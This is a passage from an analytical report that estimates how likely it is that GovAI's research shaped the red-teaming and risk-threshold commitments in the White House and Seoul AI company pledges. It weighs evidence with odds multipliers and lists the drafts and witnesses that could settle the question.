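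The middle values multiply the odds by 1.6, which raises a prior from 0.10 to 0.15, or from 0.25 to 0.35. The central figure is about 0.24, but the outer range is very wide, from 0.05 to 0.64. The secondments and the work on thresholds may not be independent, since officials who worked with GovAI could have encouraged it to study thresholds. Leaving out the work on thresholds lowers the central figure to 0.20.

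As with red-teaming, the prior has the largest effect. Among the findings, the secondments matter most, and an assessor could realistically learn more about them. If a secondee worked on the thresholds paragraph, a multiplier of 5 would be reasonable instead of the middle value of 1.4, and the central figure would rise to 0.52. The multiplier wouldn't be higher because she might have taken the paragraph from a company's framework or from her new colleagues. If every secondee had left before the drafting began or had worked on something else, a multiplier of 0.7 would lower the figure to 0.13.

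The thresholds claim is more plausible than the red-teaming claim, but still more likely false than true. GovAI's contacts with the UK government raise its probability more than any similarity between the texts does.

### What the pledges left out

Licensing is the most prominent proposal that neither pledge adopted. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy the most advanced models and perhaps to develop them, though they thought this justified only for the highest-risk activities. O'Brien and Miller report that the president of Microsoft, one of the signatories, supported a "licensing regime for highly capable models" on the day of the White House pledge. But licensing needs a law, which a voluntary pledge can't provide, so the proposal's absence is almost no evidence of whether the drafters had read the paper.

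Other omissions are more informative, because companies could have promised the omitted practices without legislation. Seven of the survey's 50 practices had the support of 98% of respondents. The White House text includes or at least mentions three of them: red-teaming, tests for dangerous capabilities and risk assessment before release. It leaves out third-party audits of models, restrictions on how people use a model, monitoring after release, and internal review of research before publication. Third-party audits ranked slightly above red-teaming in the survey. If the drafters had used the survey as a checklist, they would have had to drop the higher-ranked practice and keep one that the leading companies already followed. The companies' willingness to sign explains that choice better than the experts' opinions do.

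The White House text also doesn't commit companies to act on what their red teams find. Anderljung and colleagues had asked for a rule requiring this two weeks earlier, and Ee and O'Brien pointed out the gap soon after the announcement. The Seoul text filled the gap ten months later. GovAI had therefore publicly identified the missing rule before any company published a policy containing one. This is the strongest documentary evidence for the thresholds claim, although the companies and the UK government are still the more direct sources. An assessor would need evidence that someone at Anthropic, OpenAI or the UK government took the rule from GovAI's work.

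### Records and testimony that would settle the claims

The most useful record for the red-teaming claim is the first draft that mentions outside testers or the five risks, along with its covering email. The claim fails if that draft came from a company or from White House staff before GovAI's work had reached them. It becomes much stronger if the five risks appeared only after someone had circulated one of GovAI's papers, particularly if the covering email mentions the paper.

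The president's records will not be open to requests until 2030, but many other people have copies. Each of the seven companies negotiated the text and could release its drafts. The administration also consulted 20 governments, several of which have freedom-of-information laws. An assessor could ask the UK government for the version it received in 2023. Even one dated intermediate version would show whether the list of risks was in the text by that date.

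The most useful witnesses are the White House officials who kept the working text and the company staff who commented on the first undertaking. Leung could say whether OpenAI's list of tests came from the February workshop or existed before it. Le Roux could say what she took from GovAI to Anthropic. An assessor should ask both for documents from the time.

For the thresholds claim, the assessor needs the UK government's drafts from early 2024, the companies' comments on them, and drafts of the statement that the 27 countries agreed. These would show when the word "intolerable" first appeared and whether that was in the companies' text or the governments' text. GovAI could supply its memos to UK policymakers, the dates and duties of its secondees, and the earliest draft of *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* with a list of its recipients. If the word and the emphasis on risk were in the government's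 draft before any of this material arrived, GovAI can't have supplied them. If they first appeared in a GovAI memo and then in the next government draft, the assessor should ask the secondee or official who made the change what they would have written without the memo.
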